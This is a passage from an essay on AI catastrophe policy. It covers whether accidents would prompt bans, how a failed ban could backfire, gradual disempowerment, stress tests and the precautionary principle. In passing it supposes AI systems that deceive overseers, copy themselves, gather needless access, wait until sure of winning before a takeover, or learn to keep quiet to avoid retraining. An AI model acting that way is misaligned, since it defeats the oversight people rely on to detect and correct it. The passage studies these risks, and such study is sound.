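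Vredenburgh objects to that last step because a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims merely as a means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support neither causing accidents nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. But choosing weaker rules partly because they will prevent fewer accidents comes uncomfortably close to allowing them in that sense. Publicizing near misses would be better, since they can teach the same lesson without killing anyone.

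A ban can also do harm if it fails. Grossi describes a world in which an accident leads to a ban and research loses its funding, but a powerful AI appears anyway, mainly by improving itself. By then, the methods for controlling it are out of date. Governments could exempt safety research from the ban, but Nielsen argues that much work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The exemption would have to favour research that helps people detect and stop dangerous systems over research that mainly makes AI more useful.

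Giving machines property rights, a remedy for revolt, could make disempowerment worse. If AI systems earned and spent their own money, Calder's companies would need human customers even less, which would weaken one of the few kinds of influence people still had.

### Warning signs and whether they would come in time

People who fear a sudden takeover look for systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or gather access they don't need. Someone has to notice this behavior, and governments have to find it convincing enough to act on. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and a small change to the system would not have prevented it. AI clearly caused the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack meets neither of the other conditions, since it killed nobody and known methods would have stopped it.

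Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely to happen. The following figures are invented, and treat each size of accident separately.

| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then leads to a ban | Chance of a ban by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Large | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

On these figures, medium-sized accidents offer the most hope of preventing catastrophe. But accidents have only sometimes led people to give up a technology. The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of the airship, while cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal everywhere. If a machine waited until it was sure of winning, there might be no accident before the takeover.

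Accidents are an even worse guide to accumulative risk. Vredenburgh explains that banks held less and less cash in reserve in the decades before the financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until it reached a tipping point. A long period without disasters may therefore mean that society is resilient, or that it is using up its reserves.

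Central banks run *stress tests* to work out how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and other institutions could do something similar. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day, with extra staff standing by, and count how many patients it treated. If the number fell every year, this would be a warning long before any real blackout. Nobody yet knows how to run such a test for a whole society, and Kasirzadeh leaves open which early signals would show that a tipping point was near.

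The signs of gradual disempowerment would probably appear early enough to act on. A finance ministry can easily see how much of its revenue depends on wages and what a month's strike would cost. But these figures change slowly, so no single year looks like an emergency.

This is a problem for the precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose a government refuses any policy with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each year's new AI adds a 0.05% chance. No single year breaks the rule, but over thirty years the risk adds up to about 1.5%. Vredenburgh points out that the principle leaves open whether to judge each year separately or all thirty together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal decision-maker would take into account that this year's AI makes next year's harder to refuse, because society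 comes to depend on it. They are right about the ideal, but a minister who faces an election in two years has little incentive to think that way.

Machines preparing to revolt might give clearer signs, since a party that wants a better deal usually has to ask for one. But if engineers retrained every system that complained, the remaining systems might learn to keep quiet. People who use AI to dominate others also tend to leave familiar signs, such as arrests, closed newspapers and postponed elections. Citizens hardly need new research to recognize these, but the officials with the most power to respond may be the ones giving the orders.
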